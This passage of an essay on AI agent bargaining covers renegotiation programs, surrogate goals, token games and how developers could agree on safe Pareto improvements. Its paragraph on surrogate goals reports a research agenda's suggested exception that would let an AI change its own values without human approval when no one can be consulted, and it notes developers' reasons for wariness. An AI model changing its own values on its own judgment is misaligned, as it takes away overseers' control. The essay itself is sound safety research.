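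The two parliaments can do better by telling their commissions not to raise armies, and to treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were worth −3. Such a clash is harmless and actually leaves each country with 1. The commissions face the same apparent stakes as before, so they settle on the same terms whenever they would have settled, and each country gets 1 whenever they would have gone to war. Each parliament makes its instruction conditional on the other's, because a country that disarmed alone would invite invasion.

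The argument relies on two assumptions about the commissions. The first is that they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that removing such options doesn't change how they play. The second is that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. The parliaments don't have to estimate the probability of war, which suits owners who delegate because they can't predict how a negotiation will go.

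The second assumption is hard to meet in practice. A commission that knows an unarmed clash is harmless may demand the desert more readily, and the other country can't easily check that the commission is following its instructions. Oesterheld later pointed out a gap in the reasoning, which the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda discusses. The new instructions are better for both countries than telling the commissions to play the original game, but they are not necessarily better than every other instruction a parliament could give, such as an order to send the army no matter what.

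### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, start instead from any program an agent might have used. They assume that agents can read each other's code. Each owner can add a renegotiation routine to its agent's original program, which then works as follows:

1. The program checks whether the other agent can renegotiate too. If not, it acts as it originally would have.
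2. If so, it works out what would happen if both agents followed their original programs.
3. If that outcome is wasteful, it proposes one that is better for both.
4. If the two proposals match, both agents carry them out. Otherwise, they act as they originally would have.

Two separately written programs may not propose the same outcome, so in a more flexible version each program names a set of outcomes it would accept, and the agents choose from the overlap. In the cluster example, A can name every outcome in which B gets 0 and A gets anything from 0 to 100, and B can name the same set with the roles swapped. The only outcome in both sets is 0 for each, so the agents find the same replacement for sabotage without discussing what is fair.

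A risks little by naming this set. Every outcome in it is better for A than sabotage, and none gives B more than B would have had by conceding all 100 hours, so B has no reason to bargain harder to reach one. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, each agent is willing to extend its set in this way, and that no agent then ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded. In their scheduling example, each of two agents gets 3 if they meet at its own favourite time, 1 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they don't meet. An agent that fully concedes gets 1, so each is guaranteed at least 1.

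The guarantee can't be higher, because an agent that is confident the other will give in may refuse any replacement above 0 each. From 0 each, A can still hope that B will agree to give it all 100 hours. If the replacement were 20 each, A could hope for at most 80, because any improvement would have to leave B with at least 20. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that agents with some beliefs still end up barely above the guarantee, even after renegotiating over many rounds.

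So the guarantee doesn't help when a failed deal is no worse than conceding. If the two agents had walked away from the cluster, each would have had 0 even without the guarantee. In the project example, an agent that claimed its Kalai-Smorodinsky share would still get nothing against one that claimed its Nash share.

### What agents must believe and verify

The guarantee in Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* requires agents to know each other's options and payoffs, although the three researchers think conditional disclosure of private information could relax this requirement. Agents must also commit independently, without treating their own choice as a way to influence the other's. The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda reports unpublished work in which the core argument doesn't seem to need independence, but the researchers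 haven't finished checking it.

Each agent must be able to verify the other's code, including how it would have responded to a different program. Otherwise, A can't tell whether B is demanding 60 only because A has agreed to soften the consequences.

The last condition is that no agent expects its own willingness to renegotiate to make its counterpart bargain harder. The argument for this is that if A offers the fallback only to agents that haven't raised their demands, B would lose the fallback by raising its own. But B might refuse to renegotiate and demand more from any agent that is willing to, without looking at the details of that agent's program. The agenda also notes that the 2024 algorithm offers the fallback to any program of the right type, so a counterpart has little to lose by renegotiating more aggressively. It suggests that a conditional offer would fix this, but this has yet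 to be confirmed formally.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is another way to make threats less harmful. An agent designs its successor to care about something new slightly more than the original goal. Suppose a rival might threaten to destroy agent A's research data. A could give its successor an equally strong aversion to the deletion of a worthless file. If the successor is as likely to give in to a threat against the file as to one against the data, and the rival finds the threat against the file slightly easier to carry out, the rival will threaten the file instead. If the rival then deletes the file, A's owner loses nothing of value.

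Other agents might need to verify only A's new goal, not how A would have behaved without it, though the Center on Long-Term Risk treats this as an open question. A surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments.

Adopting a surrogate goal can conflict with other safety rules. A developer might forbid its AI from changing its own values without human approval. If a war had left no humans to ask, that rule would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal. The agenda suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. Developers have reason to be wary of this, because the AI would have to judge for itself whether the exception applied.

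### Disagreement over which improvement to adopt

Agents could replace sabotage with many outcomes besides 0 each. A might propose 60 hours for itself and 40 for B, and B might propose the reverse. Both agents would do far better under either proposal than the −40 each gets from sabotage, but if neither gives way, they sabotage each other anyway. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. In their desert example, the problem would arise if one of the possible improvements let the first country annex the desert peacefully.

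They reply that a country can still benefit by accepting whichever improvement the other demands, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. This avoids the war but favours the more stubborn side, as happened when agents that accepted several welfare functions met agents that accepted only one. The overlapping sets in the 2024 paper avoid this problem because they are designed to secure only the guaranteed minimum. The claim that safe Pareto improvements need no agreement on fairness therefore holds for that minimum, given the conditions on beliefs and verification. To be sure of more, the agents need a common way to divide the additional gains.

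The agents also need a method for picking one outcome when their sets share several. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing this method isn't another bargaining problem, because each agent can adjust its set to get the same result under any method. They compare the choice to agreeing on a programming language.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, measured how often players would disagree. They generated 350,000 random two-player games and looked for several kinds of improvement. In one, players give their delegates new instructions. In another, players promise in advance what they will do for each combination of choices in a token game, then write down their choices. The table shows percentages of all games.

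| Kind of improvement | At least one exists | Only one player can gain | Both prefer the same one | They prefer different ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | 6.4 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| New instructions with payments | 12.1 | 0 | 4.7 | 7.4 |
| Token game | 9.0 | 1.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3 | 33.0 | 4.9 | 8.4 |

Payments make improvements possible in more games, but they also make the players more likely to disagree about which improvement to choose. Among games in which both players could gain from a token game, the players preferred different versions 39 per cent of the time without payments and 63 per cent with them. These figures come from random games, which may not resemble real negotiations, and the researchers valued each improvement as if every outcome of the original game were equally likely. Real agents would also have private beliefs about how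 the original game would go, which could make agreement harder.

### Whether cheaper conflict raises demands

An agent that expects conflict to do less damage may take more risks. Suppose A thinks B will probably ask for only 40 hours but might insist on 50. A can safely ask for 50. If a clash leads to sabotage that leaves A with a net loss of 40 hours, asking for 60 is worthwhile only if A is more than 90 per cent sure that B will ask for 40, since 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 40 = 50. If a clash only means that A gets no hours, the threshold falls to about 83 per cent.

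At 85 per cent, A would therefore ask for 50 hours without the improvement and 60 with it. If B insists on 50 with the improvement in place, B gets nothing, whereas it would have got its 50 hours without it. The improvement is safe for B only if A's demand stays the same, so B has reason to refuse it unless B can confirm that.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda offers two possible tests. The first, participation independence, requires A to make the same demand it would have made if B hadn't taken part. Renegotiation programs pass this test in the 2024 model because they keep the original demand whether or not the other agent renegotiates. The second, foreknowledge independence, requires A to make the same demand it would have made had it known from the start that B wouldn't take part.

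An agent can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose A expects most agents to accept the improvement and therefore commits to demanding 60 from everyone. B can't lower that demand by refusing, so A passes the first test. But A would have demanded only 50 if it had known that B would refuse, so it fails the second. The first test is enough for the 2024 result, and the agenda leaves open whether agents also need to pass the second. Developers still have a reason to want agents to pass both, because inflated demands make sabotage more likely when A meets an agent that refuses.

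Another obstacle is that an agent might opt out to signal aggressiveness, according to a later post summarised on the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page. Participation independence wouldn't remove this motive if other agents rewarded the signal.

### Keeping the stakes in proportion

Token games instead deal with higher demands by improving all the outcomes together. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example, based on Chicken, player 2 has the extra option of conceding, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never choose this, because swerving is always better. But the total of 8 is higher than the players can otherwise reach, so they can use this option and share the payoff. The table shows player 1's payoff first.

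| What the players write down | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If only player 1 writes "dare", for instance, player 2 concedes and player 1 transfers 3 to player 2. Every payoff moves halfway towards 5, so the differences between outcomes halve and neither player has a new reason to dare. Keeping those proportions requires a crash to remain unpleasant, so if both write "dare", they draw lots and still crash 5 times in 12.

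This version needs less transparency than delegates with altered preferences. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* that a court or the other players can see afterwards whether everyone kept their promises, without knowing how anyone made a decision.

In the cluster example, every deal that uses all the hours totals 100, so the agents have no larger total to share. For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest selling a contract to an outsider. If the demands clashed, the owners would share the hours peacefully and pay the outsider the equivalent of 180 hours, the difference between a total of 100 and the −80 that sabotage would have left. Each owner would still end up at −40, apart from its share of the sale price, so the contract wouldn't tempt either agent to demand more by making conflict less harmful to its owner. An outsider that put the chance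 of a clash at 5 per cent would pay up to 9 hours' worth for the contract, or 4.5 to each owner. Since the outsider would profit from a clash, it must have no way to influence the agents.

### What developers would have to agree on

A safe Pareto improvement requires less of developers than a shared rule, but also achieves less. The table compares three degrees of agreement, using the example in which both agents would otherwise demand 60 and end up at −40.

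| Agreement | What developers have to settle | What it secures | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shared rule | The rule, its inputs, how to break ties and how to respond to deviations | A complete deal, such as 50 hours each | Agents use different figures, or one hasn't accepted the rule |
| Short list of acceptable rules | Which rules are acceptable, common inputs and how to switch between rules | A complete deal if the agents accept a rule in common, often on the less flexible agent's terms | The agents have no rule in common |
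| Safe Pareto improvement alone | What counts as conflict, what replaces it and how to verify that demands haven't risen | 0 each instead of −40 | One agent won't take part, or the agents insist on different replacements |

The third option needs simpler inputs. To replace sabotage with a payoff of 0 for each agent, the agents only have to know that both prefer getting nothing to being sabotaged. They don't need the detailed utilities that the Nash rule requires.

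A safe Pareto improvement comes closer to matching a shared rule when the conflict it replaces would be more destructive. In the cluster example, sabotage leaves the two owners with a total of −80, and a shared rule would give them 100. Replacing sabotage with 0 each recovers 80 of the lost 180, or 44 per cent. If sabotage left each owner with −1,000, the replacement would recover 2,000 of the lost 2,100, or 95 per cent. If the agents would otherwise have walked away with 0 each, it would recover nothing.

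A safe Pareto improvement makes sense as a substitute for a shared rule mainly when a catastrophe is possible, because avoiding the worst outcome then matters far more than completing the deal. Even in those cases, developers would be taking a risk if they relied on this protection alone, because the theory is at an early stage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) describes initial work on testing whether models make commitments that would unwisely rule out such improvements, and says that very limited capacity is holding back progress.

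A milder replacement for conflict works better as a backstop. Signatories would follow the shared rule first and use the replacement only if the talks failed. The rule would also help the backstop work, because a published formula with checkable inputs would show that milder conflict hadn't raised signatories' demands.

Developers that reject the shared rule could still adopt the backstop, because it doesn't require their agents to demand less. If one of their agents insisted on 60 hours against a signatory's 50, the talks would still fail, but neither side would suffer sabotage. The standard should therefore let developers adopt the backstop without the rule.
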